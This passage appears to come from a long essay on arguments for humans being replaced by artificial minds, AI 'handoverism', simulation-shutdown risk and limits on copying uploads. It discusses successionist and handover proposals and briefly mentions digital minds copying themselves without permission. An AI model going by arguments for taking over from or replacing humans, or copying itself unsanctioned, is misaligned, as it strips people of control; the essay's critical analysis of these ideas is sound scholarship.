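Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes much further and argues that we should bring about our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the Earth's resources. He assumes we will be able to build minds that match ours in every morally important way, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes we will be able to leave out our worst flaws, such as cruelty, prejudice and bodies that wear out, fairly easily.

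The moral part of the argument starts from our duties to future generations. Suppose we burn cheap fuel and people in 2200 suffer as a result. If we had chosen differently, different couples would have met and had different children, so the people who suffer would never have existed. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that we harmed them, yet most of us think burning the fuel was wrong. Shiller infers that we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. And if it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain to ourselves, he sees no good reason to deny that we should make it much better when doing so takes only a small sacrifice.

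Shiller argues that if we replaced ourselves, the land, energy and raw materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would have artificial children, or each generation would be smaller than the last until no humans remained. He doesn't say that we would be obliged to do this, only that it would be "the good and decent thing".

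He considers the objection that flaws and struggles make human life meaningful. If so, he replies, we could give artificial creatures flaws too, including gambling problems and hopeless love lives, and humans are very unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery already. Medicine might improve us, he argues, but starting from scratch is probably easier, and even perfect humans would still need a lot of farmland. As for diversity, designed minds could differ from one another much more than people do, and a token number of humans could go on living in small communities.

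That concession brings Shiller fairly close to Shulman and Bostrom in practice, since all three would let some humans live among a much larger digital population. But Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% of an enormous economy could support billions of people, while Shiller's few small communities would be far more vulnerable to accidents.

The claim that we would lose little by being replaced seems doubtful. Many people want children and grandchildren more than almost anything else. Shiller says the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny, but this would comfort only those who thought of the machines as their progeny. The others would keep having babies. If their children mostly did the same, the human population would recover, just as it would if a minority refused to upload.

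The argument that humans should make way for better minds would also count against uploads. An uploaded lawyer would no longer have joint pain, but she would still have her temper and her prejudices.

Shiller allows that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

### Do we owe anything to minds that do not exist?

People with "person-affecting" views think morality is about making people happy and doesn't require us to create more happy people. In the strictest version, one future can be better than another only if it is better for some particular person. On this view, an artificial creature that nobody ever builds has lost nothing, so we have no reason to make room for it.

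This blocks Shiller's argument, but it also seems to excuse burning the fuel. Shulman and Bostrom reject the strict view largely for this reason. Mathers thinks they move too quickly, because someone can believe that adding happy people is morally neutral without believing that an action is good only if it benefits a particular person. But Shiller's argument may still work under a less strict view. If we should prefer better-off future people when some will exist anyway, then it seems we should also prefer well-off artificial creatures to less happy humans.

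Person-affecting views do little to help humans once super-beneficiaries exist, because super-beneficiaries are then actual beings with their own interests. Agar therefore argues that humans have a moral reason not to create beings with such strong claims.

### How sure would we have to be?

Doubt about machine consciousness is another way out, and Shiller calls it "very reasonable", especially if the claim is that we could never know. A small doubt isn't enough for someone who wants to maximise expected well-being, though. Suppose that digital minds get 120 months of life from the energy that gives a human one, and that there is a probability *p* that they are conscious. They are then the better bet whenever

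120 × *p* > 1,

which means whenever *p* is above about 0.8%. Few people who doubt that machines can be conscious are more than 99% sure.

But replacement cannot be undone, and little would be lost by waiting in comparison. If a digital civilisation could last a million years, spending the first thousand years studying consciousness would use up 0.1% of that time. *The importance of getting digital consciousness right* warns that people may not wait. The public could meet apparently conscious machines long before experts agree about them, and decide that they are conscious. Out of kindness, people could then commit humanity to a future populated mostly by zombies, which would be Bostrom's uninhabited society.

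As Shiller points out, someone who relies on this doubt has not answered the moral question. If scientists showed that the machines were conscious and very happy, that person would have no argument left.

### Frank Hong's rule

The philosopher Frank Hong looked for an answer that would still work then, even for people who think only well-being matters. He noticed that almost all their theories favour replacement. Suppose we replace one happy human, with a well-being of 1, by ten super-beneficiaries with a well-being of 100 each. Total well-being rises from 1 to 1,000, and the average rises too. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the badly off, might count the square root of each individual's well-being. The human then counts for 1 and the ten super-beneficiaries for 10 each, or 100 in all, so replacement is still better, and repeating the swap often enough would leave no humans.

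Hong's solution, which he calls group prioritarianism, is to apply the square root to whole groups:

goodness = √(total well-being of super-beneficiaries) + √(total well-being of humans).

Suppose there are 100 units of resources. Each unit produces 1 unit of well-being if humans get it and 1,000 if super-beneficiaries do.

| Humans' share of resources | Total well-being | Score under Hong's rule |
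|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10.00 |
| 50% | 50,050 | 230.68 |
| 0.1% | 99,900.1 | 316.39 |
| 0% | 100,000 | 316.23 |

A utilitarian would choose the last row and let humanity die out. Hong's rule favours leaving humans 0.1%, because the first bit of well-being in a group that has none adds a lot to the score. If super-beneficiaries are *e* times as efficient as humans, the best human share under this rule is 1/(*e* + 1). This is about 0.8% when *e* is 120, as in the energy example, and 0.01% when *e* is 10,000, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's proposed split.

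Under this rule, extinction is no longer the best outcome, but it scores only 0.05% less than the best division. A small additional benefit from removing humans could therefore make extinction the best outcome again. The square root is also just one possible choice. With a logarithm, the best division is half and half, and losing either group entirely is infinitely bad. Hong does not say which curve is correct, although the choice can raise humanity's share from a thousandth to a half.

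The rule's implications also depend on how individuals are grouped. If everyone belongs to one group, the rule becomes ordinary utilitarianism, and if each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Both favour replacement. Hong suggests that a division matters morally if it helps explain large differences in well-being, as the one between humans and super-beneficiaries does. Uploads could fall on either side of this division. If they count as humans, biological humans could disappear without the human group losing anything. If fast, cheap uploads count as super-beneficiaries, people would change groups by uploading.

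Splitting groups creates a further problem. Take a population with a total well-being of 1,000, which scores about 32. If the majority slightly oppresses bald people until they form a separate group, there are two groups with nearly 500 each, and their combined score is almost 45. To avoid praising oppression, Hong says that we cannot rank two worlds that contain different groups. This means that we have no reason to create super-beneficiaries, as Hong wants, but also that the oppression has not made the world worse. Hong admits that this result is unsavoury and accepts it as one of the drawbacks of defending human survival.

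### The successionists of 2025 and 2026

Hong thought that philosophers who considered replacement obligatory might be a danger to humanity. By 2025, some people in the technology industry openly favoured replacement, though mostly for other reasons. According to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, AI researchers and philosophers met that year for a symposium called "Worthy Successor". Its organiser, Daniel Faggella, wants advanced AI to become so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a second symposium, held in New York in September 2025. When the former congressman Brad Carson said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed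 with him.

Vox calls such people "AI successionists". Some of them compare humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and loads the main system. In 2014, Elon Musk wrote that he hoped we were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he has recast this warning as a possible success, though he still has concerns about AI safety. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes his post from 5 October, which calls spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The scientist Gary Marcus replied that it was terrifying to see the world's richest man ready to replace humans with machines. The metaphor doesn't necessarily mean that humans would be replaced, since a bootloader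 normally stays on the disk after it has done its job.

Musk doesn't say in his post whether the superintelligence would be happy or even conscious. *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena Magazine, similarly treats making our successors as humanity's purpose, and includes the line "man evolved to mine the silicon". This argument is much weaker than Shiller's, because he at least identifies someone who would benefit, whereas an unconscious superintelligence could fill the galaxy without benefiting anyone.

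In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) rejects the view, which he once held, that humans should step aside for AI. He still finds parts of the case compelling. We are organic machines, he writes, and nothing in science or engineering requires that humans always be superior. But superior ability alone certainly doesn't mean we should step aside, since chess programs have beaten the best humans for decades without gaining any right to people's property.

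Each side has also tried to explain away the other's beliefs. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that the case for replacing humanity attracts people because it makes a frightening prospect easier to accept. Losing humanity seems less tragic, for example, if humans are cruel, irrational apes. Shiller compares our attachment to our own species to biases about sex and race. Both may be right about people's motives, but an argument can be sound even if people have bad reasons for liking it.

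A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post against successionism, took a less extreme position. He imagined a forest better than any that exists today. He would be delighted to have it somewhere on Earth and would let it replace many poorer forests, but not all of them. Hong's rule, which uses square roots, recommends roughly the same for minds.

### Successors who used to be us

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the new label draws attention away from a much more common view. Many people in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by AI still want "posthumans" to take over from our species, provided they are transformed versions of ourselves. Some hope to become posthuman by uploading. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time when a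 journalist asked whether the human race should survive. He said yes, then explained that he wanted technology to transform people radically and make them immortal.

Torres is right that uploading humanity and replacing it with Shiller's successors could both end with no biological humans. But if uploading preserves a person, people who exist now could benefit from it, so even a strict person-affecting view could favour it. Shiller's successors would be new individuals, and that difference matters to many people. An upload's claim to be one of us therefore depends on the unsettled question of whether people survive uploading.

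### Handing over control

In the autumn of 2026, the argument shifted from whether AI should replace humans to whether it should rule them. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, separates people who welcome extinction from a larger group who want humans to live comfortably under a benevolent AI. Critics call the second view "handoverism". Teslo's main example is an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote that if we had a godlike AI and were satisfied that it shared our values, we might as well ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She asks how anyone could be sure that it shared our values, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, says that Alexander's proposal gave him the same feeling as watching a friend prompt an AI for a couple of days and set a world record in a computer game he had never played.

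Few people at the AI companies defend handover in public. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have rejected it, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied wanting to surrender human free will to AI. But Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them has a workable alternative. He thinks the only way to avoid handover, or something at least as bad, is not to build superintelligent AI.

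Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would probably also hand control to digital minds. Humans with 0.01% of the world's resources could not defend their share against the owners of the other 99.99%, so they would keep it only as long as the digital majority let them.

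## Simulations that might cause our own world to be switched off

If our world is a simulation, whoever runs it could switch it off, so even a digital majority would depend on their goodwill. Bostrom put this danger third among the sudden extinctions on his 2002 list. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), the philosopher Preston Greene argues that we might cause the shutdown ourselves by simulating our own past.

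### Bostrom's argument

An ancestor simulation is a detailed simulation of a civilisation's own past, including the minds in it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if advanced civilisations run many of these, then most people with experiences like ours live in one. Suppose that a fraction *f* of civilisations like ours eventually run ancestor simulations, that each of those runs *N* of them, and that every history, simulated or not, contains the same number of people. Each unsimulated history then has *f* × *N* simulated ones to go with it, so the simulated fraction of all people is

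f × N / (f × N + 1).

If 1% of civilisations survive long enough, a tenth of the survivors are interested, and each of those runs a million simulations, then *f* is 0.001, *f* × *N* is 1,000, and 1,000 out of every 1,001 people (99.9%) live in simulations. A million is a modest number, since by an estimate Greene calls conservative, one advanced computer could run all of human history a million times every second.

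Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run ancestor simulations, almost none of the survivors want to run them, or we are probably living in one. He saw little reason to favour any of the three, which puts the chance that we live in a simulation at about a third. Chalmers estimates it at about 25%, according to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023).

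Thomas (2021) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that the chance that we live in a simulation could be much higher, even if simulations are fairly unlikely. Suppose that if we are not in a simulation, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that simulated people like us outnumber the originals by 100 to 1. Compared with being an original in a universe with simulations, we are then nine times as likely to be an original in a universe without them, and 100 times as likely to be simulated. The chance that we live in a simulation is therefore 100 out of 110, or about 91%.

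### Greene's four premises

Greene's case against building ancestor simulations comes down to four premises:

1. If we are about to run ancestor simulations, we have strong evidence that we live in one.
2. Simulations within simulations all use the computers of the ground level, the world that nobody is simulating, and could become very expensive for the people there.
3. Those people might well limit the expense by ending any simulation whose inhabitants start running their own.
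4. It is irrational to run an experiment unless the chance that it will destroy us is exceedingly small.

The first premise follows from Bostrom's three options. At present, we can suppose that civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate their ancestors, or lose interest in doing so. A civilisation about to run such simulations has done neither, so only the third option seems to remain, which is that it is almost certainly living in a simulation itself.

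The second risk is that simulations could run simulations of their own. If every world runs 1,000 others, there are 1,000 simulations one level down, a million two levels down and a billion three levels down. The worst case is a simulation so faithful that it includes a working copy of the computer running it, which runs another copy, and so on forever. Greene calls this the hanging problem, because the program would never finish.

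Greene bases the third premise on what programmers do today. When a program gets stuck in an endless loop or uses up the memory, they usually kill it and start again. The simulators could instead alter our physics so that simulation computers don't work, or alter us so that we never want to build them. But if they were historians studying what caused the First World War, they would run the period many times with slightly different starting conditions and look for patterns. A world with altered physics or people would be useless to them.

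Greene adds that we couldn't escape the problem by designing our own simulations carefully. If we program them to stop before their inhabitants build simulations, that is evidence that somebody programmed ours the same way. If we allow five levels of simulation and then stop, we have to consider that we may be on the fifth.

The fourth premise comes from ordinary scientific practice. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva, physicists checked whether its collisions could destroy the world, and concluded that they could not. Greene thinks that if they had found even a 0.001% chance, they should have gone ahead only for extreme benefits that nobody could get more safely. For 8 billion people, a 0.001% chance of extinction means 80,000 expected deaths.

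Greene doesn't estimate the chance that an ancestor simulation would end the world. But if we accept Chalmers's 25%, and think there is a 1% chance that simulators would end a world for running one, the risk is 0.25%. That is 250 times the level that Greene thinks would have been almost impossible to justify at the collider. Someone who still wants to run the simulation has to argue that one of these numbers is far too high.

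### Margaret's program

Greene illustrates the decision with an imaginary computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of versions of her own past. The program ends any version in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it, and lets the other simulated Margarets live out a natural lifespan. Margaret would find the results immensely rewarding, but she might be one of the simulated Margarets herself.

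Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is at the ground level and −1 if she is in a simulation, and gives refusing a value of 0. If *p* is the chance that she is in a simulation, given that she runs the program, the expected value of running it is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

This is negative whenever *p* is above a half. If the original Margaret would run the program too, there are millions of simulated Margarets for one original, so *p* is nearly 1. The values also make the research look better than it is, because they treat its benefit as equal to the harm of dying. If dying were 1,000 times as bad as the research is good, she should run the program only if *p* were below about 0.1%.

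If Margaret refuses, the original Margaret probably refused too, since she had the same reasons. In that case there are no simulated Margarets, and the one deciding now is the original. Greene infers that, if our situation is like hers, we should believe that our world is not a simulation and should still never build ancestor simulations.

Margaret's choice can't change which world she is in. It is only evidence about which one she is in, and philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should guide a decision. Evidential decision theory rates an action by what you would expect to be true if you learned that you had taken it, and by that standard she should refuse. Causal decision theory rates an action only by what it would cause, and some versions give her no stable answer. The surer she is that she will run the program, the surer she should be that it would kill her. But the surer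 she is that she will refuse, the safer running it seems. Greene thinks running it is irrational on any sensible view.

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, point out that our simulators may be aliens who don't reason as we do. In a large enough universe, somebody will take the risk, so our refusing to run simulations would be poor evidence that nobody is simulating us, which undermines the comforting half of Greene's conclusion. The argument doesn't make running simulations any safer, because if it is right, we might be in a simulation whatever we decide.

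### Who gets as far as the switch?

Thomas rejects the first premise. Suppose the ground level runs 100 simulations, and each of those runs 100 more, which run none. Only 101 of the 10,101 worlds then contain simulations. Somebody who knows all this, but not which world she is in, has a 1 in 10,101 chance of being at the ground level. If she then discovers that her world is running simulations, she must be in one of the 101, so her chance rises to 1 in 101. She almost certainly still lives in a simulation, but the discovery has made it less likely.

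Bostrom and Greene consider someone who doesn't yet know whether anybody runs simulations. For her, the laboratory also shows that civilisations can reach this stage, which makes it more likely that her own world is simulated. Whether this outweighs the opposing evidence depends on how many simulated worlds get as far as hers has.

Suppose the simulators let 1,000 worlds run until a civilisation in each is about to switch on its own simulation machine. Then 1,000 of the 1,001 civilisations that reach this point are simulated, and switching on the machine would be disastrous for nearly all of them. But if the simulators stop every world a year earlier, any civilisation that reaches this point must be at the ground level and can switch on its machine safely. Greene's argument therefore assumes that the simulators would let us build the machine but would end our world if we used it.

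Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, thought that simulations of our era would probably end when the technology to create them first became widely available, which he estimated at 2050. If the simulators chose the date in advance, we could not save ourselves by refusing to build simulations. Jenkins concluded that planning beyond that date was futile, but even someone who thinks we probably live in such a simulation should plan for the chance that we don't.

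### From proportions to ourselves

Even if 99.9% of people like us live in simulations, we need a further premise to conclude that we probably do. Bostrom uses the "bland indifference principle", which holds that when we can't tell which group we belong to, our confidence of being in each group should match its share of the population. Thomas compares this to a smoker who knows that one in fifteen smokers develops lung cancer. If she knows nothing else relevant, she should put her own chance at one in fifteen.

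Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, objects that what we know about our own case should outweigh general proportions. A smoker who has just had a clear scan shouldn't still put their risk of disease at one in fifteen because that is the rate among smokers. We may have similar evidence that we aren't simulated. We seem to know that the universe is billions of years old, vast and mostly lifeless, whereas simulators would save effort by computing a small inhabited region and making the rest look real. If we do know that the distant galaxies exist, we probably aren't in a simulation.

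Thomas considers this the most interesting objection to his argument. One reply is that people in a good simulation would see the same sky and feel just as sure about it, so our only evidence is how the sky looks. Thomas finds this kind of reply defensible but admits he has no compelling argument for it. Still, it is hard to see what evidence we could cite that a simulated astronomer couldn't.

The argument also assumes that simulated people would be conscious. Greene says most philosophers of mind accept that minds can run on something other than a brain, but Godfrey-Smith treats this as an open question. Mass uploading is so dangerous because computers might not be able to be conscious. But if they can't be, we know that we aren't running on one, because we are conscious, and so we aren't in danger of being switched off with a simulation.

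### Slowing the world down or faking its results

The second premise is weaker than the billion simulations three levels down make it look. Anything we simulate has to run on computers we have built. If those computers can do 10^30 operations per second, our simulators have to supply that many, whether we use them for ancestor simulations or weather forecasts. All the levels below us have to share that amount, and each level can pass down only part of its resources, as Turchin and colleagues note.

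Greene replies to a similar objection that other technologies need a bounded and in principle predictable amount of computing, while ancestor simulations multiply without limit unless someone stops them. But our hardware limits ancestor simulations too. The amount of computing our simulators need depends on how much we do, so Hanson's cities of uploads could be as great a burden as a historian's simulations. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the Bitcoin network was using about 10^23 operations per second in 2019. At Hanson's figure of 10^15 operations per second per brain, that would add about 1% to the computing needed to simulate 8 billion human minds. Sixty trillion uploads would multiply the number of minds by 7,500.

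If we did come to need too much computing power, the simulators could slow us down. For example, if our demand grew a thousandfold, they could keep the same machines and take a thousand of their years to simulate one of ours. Our clocks and thoughts would slow down together, so we would notice nothing, and our history would turn out exactly as it would have at full speed. The simulation would still be useful to historians, but the simulators might prefer to use the machines for a new run rather than wait.

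The simulators could also cap our computing power, perhaps by preventing chips from improving beyond a certain point. We would presumably take this for a law of nature. Greene's worry about altered physics applies here, because a world whose chips stop improving would have a different history from the simulators' world.

Our simulators might use less computing power by faking the results of our simulations. Thomas remarks that a person in a simulation laboratory cannot directly observe what happens inside the computers. Simulators with a million histories in their archives could display one of those on our screens instead of computing a new one. This would take almost no extra computation, and our history would continue with us believing that we had run an ancestor simulation. The simulators would therefore have alternatives to ending our world, although nobody can say whether they would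 use them.

### What the simulators might want

If we live in a simulation, everything we know about programmers and computers comes from inside it. The ground level might have different physics and far more computing power than we can imagine. Greene acknowledges that the third premise extrapolates from our own habits. The extrapolation is reasonable if the simulators are our descendants, who would at least share our history, but much less so if they are aliens, as Turchin and colleagues think more likely. Aliens might simulate many possible civilisations to find out why they see no others, and would probably have little interest in the causes of the First World War.

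In *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024) suggest that the simulators may be simulated themselves. If there are two simulated levels below the unsimulated world and we are equally likely to be on either, there is a 50% chance that our simulators are simulated too. With ten such levels, the chance is 90%. Simulators who suspected this would be very interested in what happens to a society that starts building simulations. They might even end worlds that seemed unlikely to discover the truth, in which case the cautious course would be the opposite of what Greene advises.

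This resembles a standard objection to Pascal's wager, that a different god might punish exactly the people who follow Pascal's advice. Greene replies that the stakes here are finite, so we can compare how likely the two possibilities are. That is correct, but the comparison requires evidence about the simulators. The best evidence on Greene's side is that at any ground level with finite resources, computing probably uses some of them, which gives the people there at least one motive for switching us off.

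The simulators might also be kind, and move us somewhere pleasant when our simulation ends. Greene compares this hope to speculative theology. Saad points out that we might be able to create some evidence for it. If building simulations is evidence about the kind of world we live in, we could set up a fund to run "salvation simulations", whose inhabitants are safe from catastrophe even though it doesn't look that way to them. The more of these we expected to exist, the more likely we would be to live in one. Margaret's inference that she is the original relies on much the same reasoning, so anyone who finds Saad's argument too convenient should probably be suspicious of hers too.

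### Experiments that might give the game away

Greene also warns about testing whether we live in a simulation. In 2012, physicists led by Martin Savage proposed looking for a pattern in high-energy cosmic rays that might appear if space were a grid of points in a computer. Greene compares such experiments to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If they find no pattern, we learn very little, because a better simulation could hide the grid. If they find one, the discovery could change our history so much that the simulation is useless for research, and the simulators may end it.

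The New York Times published a version of this warning in 2019. Alexander (2019), in *Don’t Fear The Simulators*, replied that anyone able to simulate billions of people could also monitor them closely. They would know about the experiment years in advance and could fake the result. They would also have seen the same thing in thousands or millions of other worlds. Their own civilisation presumably wondered about simulations at some point, so a world where nobody did would be a poor copy of it.

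This is a convincing answer about cosmic rays. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham add that even a successful test might change very little, because people would still have the same jobs, wars and climate, and many already believe that somebody created the world.

Alexander calls the danger of using too much computing power "a more serious concern", but expects us to have superintelligent advisers by the time it matters. Those advisers would be inside the same simulation, though, and would have no better view of the people running it than we do.

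### Ten ways for a simulation to end

Turchin and colleagues list ten reasons why a simulation might end, ordered from most to least probable in their judgement, but they give no numerical probabilities. The right-hand column, which is not part of their list, roughly indicates whether our own simulations could be the cause.

| Reason for the end | Could our own simulations cause it? |
|---|---|
| 1. We overload the simulators' computers | Yes |
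| 2. The simulation was about the arrival of human-level AI, and the AI has arrived | Partly, if the AI starts running simulations |
| 3. The simulation was about a global catastrophe, and the catastrophe happens | No |
| 4. Glitches or viruses build up | Probably not |
| 5. We find undeniable signs that we live in a simulation | Probably not, though experiments might |
| 6. The simulation has completed its task | No |
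| 7. An accident in the simulators' world, such as a power cut | No |
| 8. Somebody ends a simulation that contains our simulators | No |
| 9. Everyone inside has died, or all natural processes have stopped | No |
| 10. We cross some threshold that we don't know about | Possibly |

Turchin and colleagues put overload first because they think it follows from the simulation argument. But if the simulators could meet our demand for computing by running our world more slowly, the argument shows only that we would take a lot of computing to simulate. At least half of the listed reasons for a shutdown would also remain if we never built any simulations. Turchin and colleagues think most of the more likely kinds of simulation would end within tens to hundreds of years, whatever we do.

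The eighth reason is less worrying than it sounds. A world deep in a stack depends on every world above it, so the risks add up, but simulations often run faster than the worlds that contain them. If our world ran 1,000 times faster than the simulators' world, a 1% risk per year there would be a 1% risk per thousand of our years. If their world also ran 1,000 times faster than the one above it, a 1% risk per year at that level would be a 1% risk per million of our years.

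Saad notes that even a risk we can't influence affects how much we should expect from the distant future. If the chance of shutdown were 0.1% every year, our world would have a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years.

### No survivors and little warning

Copied workers and voluntary uploading threaten biological humans but would leave uploads alive, whereas a shutdown of our simulation would end both at once, along with any minds that people had designed from scratch. Saad considers refuges where digital minds could wait out a nuclear war or an engineered plague and then rebuild civilisation, but these would not help in a shutdown because they would be inside the simulation too.

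A shutdown could also come very early. Wages would fall and land prices would rise only once there were enormous numbers of uploads, which would give people some time to react. But a single ancestor simulation run by one research group might be enough to end the world, while nearly everyone still had a human body and a job. A ban on such simulations would therefore have to stop every group capable of running one.

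## Proposals to limit the copying of minds

Unlike a ban on ancestor simulations, limits on copying workers could help even if some people broke them. In the textbook model of the fall in wages that Hanson describes, hidden copies that add 1% to the workforce lower the wage by only about 0.3%, and even doubling the workforce lowers it by 21%. But the better a limit keeps wages up, the more people can earn by breaking it, either by making secret copies or by moving to a country without one.

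### Taxing copies

Hanson expected voters to react badly to wage competition from "machine-people", and thought they might demand a ban on uploading or copying. He advised politicians to tax uploads and copies instead, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than with no tax, but faster than without uploads.

Without any limits, the uploaded lawyer keeps copying herself until the wage falls from $100,000 to $50,000, which just covers a copy's living expenses of $30,000 and loan repayments of $20,000. If the government taxes each copy $10,000 a year, she stops when the wage reaches $60,000. Other lawyers earn more than they would without the tax, and the government has money for those who lost their jobs. A ban on copying would keep the wage at $100,000 but raise no tax revenue.

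Governments could also set a minimum wage. Hanson told io9 that the further it rose above the natural wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it with hidden copies of themselves, and that enforcement might have to be draconian. Taxes and bans would have the same problems. In the lawyer's case, the gain from hiding a copy is the wage minus the copy's $50,000 cost.

| Policy | Lawyer's wage | Yearly gain from one hidden copy |
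|---|---|---|
| No limit | $50,000 | $0 |
| Tax of $10,000 per copy | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Minimum wage of $75,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Ban on copying | $100,000 | $50,000 |

A modest tax is therefore much easier to enforce than a ban, though it also protects wages much less.

Uploaded people could legally avoid a tax on copies by running at higher speeds. If hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, one lawyer running at 1,000 times human speed does the work of 1,000 ordinary copies for about the same money, but pays tax as one person. A government that wanted to protect wages would do better to tax computing power. The fast lawyer would also age a subjective century about every five weeks. She would soon want to restart from a younger saved state, and legislators would have to decide whether that counted as copying.

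Hanson admits that governments would struggle to identify the losers, and that political systems have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone.

### Does delay make things worse?

Hanson also opposed delay, partly because it would make the change more abrupt. If the price of computing halved every two years during a twenty-year ban, hardware would become about a thousand times cheaper, so a sum that could pay for 1,000 uploads when the ban began could pay for a million when it ended. Hanson thought such a sudden transition carried a greater risk of war and unrest.

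He also thought it would be more unequal. With cheap hardware, even the first uploads could run very fast. If they ran at 1,000 times human speed, someone who uploaded a month later would compete with people who had 83 more years of experience. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might then take nearly all the jobs.

This argument is sound but leaves out some likely benefits of waiting. Hanson says early uploads would also have an advantage if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload. If scanning became cheaper during the delay, more people could upload at the start, which would make the transition more equal. People could also use the time to buy shares or agree on voting rules. And if companies have already built enormous data centres for designed AI, much of the sudden supply of hardware will exist whether or not anyone delays uploading.

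### Finding hidden copies

A hidden upload running on today's hardware would use about 20 megawatts, enough for the electricity company to notice. On a computer as efficient as a brain, it would use 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. Limits on copying would therefore be easiest to enforce while uploads were too expensive to threaten wages, and harder as uploads became cheaper and the limits more necessary.

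Many hidden copies would be held against their will. Hanson warns that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might have millions of copies tortured into slavery. Pirates wouldn't have to pay the lawyer's $30,000 in living expenses, so they could make up to that much from each copy even if copying were legal. He expects uploads to be somewhat paranoid about this, and they might avoid travelling as data and prefer bodies with skulls that self-destruct if somebody breaks in. But he told io9 that some would offer themselves as "open source ems", free for anyone to copy. No government could get all the copies back once such a mind was public.

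Digital minds might also copy themselves without permission, and researchers already test whether today's AI models can do this.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that governments will have to monitor any computer that could run a digital mind, including private ones. To protect privacy, a digital mind could carry out the inspections. It would search the whole computer, report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of everything else. Its program could be public, so that owners could check how it worked. However, the inspector could search only computers that the government knew about, and Bostrom and Shulman concede that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

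The government would then have to decide what to do with any illegal copies it found. If copies are people, deleting them would kill people who had done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, so that creating them would not help anyone win elections. But this would not discourage somebody who wanted cheap labour, and it would punish the copies for someone else's crime.

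### Adapting the right to reproduce

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the many people who oppose government limits on how many children they have would change their minds if having children were as easy as copying software. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, a single owner could have about 105,000 children a year. Even if only a few people did this, they would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom reason that if we would accept limits on humans who owned such machines, it may be fair to place similar limits on minds that can copy themselves at will.

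One possible rule would require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to support their offspring. Another would have the government issue a fixed number of permits.

A bond would protect the welfare budget but do little to keep wages from falling. If savings return 3% a year, supporting a human on $10,000 a year takes a bond of about $333,000, while supporting an upload on $100 a year takes only $3,300. Someone with $1 million could therefore create 300 uploads who would never need public money but could still look for work.

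Permits would limit the number of workers directly. If the government issued just enough tradable yearly permits to keep a lawyer's wage at $60,000, each would sell for about $10,000. This is the same amount as the tax in the table, but the money would go to the permits' original recipients. The reward for cheating would also be the same as under the tax.

In their 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman write that freedom of reproduction requires "adaptation" for AIs with superhuman abilities to reproduce. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the free speech of billionaires. They also want to regulate which minds people create, because a company that makes digital minds for profit may not care about them as a parent would. They don't consider consent a reliable safeguard, since one unusually compliant person could copy herself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Hanson's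 low-wage lawyer is such a person, but Hanson thinks her copies are glad to exist. A regulator who disagreed with him would need a standard for which lives are good enough to create, and it would be very hard to agree on one.

### Countries that allow copying

Hanson wrote in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploading until some other country developed it. He later told io9 that uploads would flourish in the few places that welcomed them quickly, and that these places "would soon dominate the world". Saad describes a similar scenario beginning in 2090. Some jurisdictions ban work by brain emulations, partly to protect human jobs, but investment moves to places that allow it. Opposition gradually fades, and emulations end up doing most of the work nearly everywhere.

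The faster economies grow, the faster a cautious country would fall behind. Suppose two economies start with equal output. If one grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the slower one still has 27% of their combined output after a century. But if one doubles every month, as Hanson predicts, and the other every two months, the slower one has only 1.5% after a year.

It would also be 64 times richer than it was at the start, so its people could live very well if the other country left them alone. Bostrom and Shulman think it might not, because a society that claimed resources in space could outgrow the others until it could easily coerce them.

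If designed AI could do the same work more cheaply than uploads, a country could ban the copying of uploads without losing much. But it would then need to limit AI to protect wages, and would face the same competition from countries that didn't.

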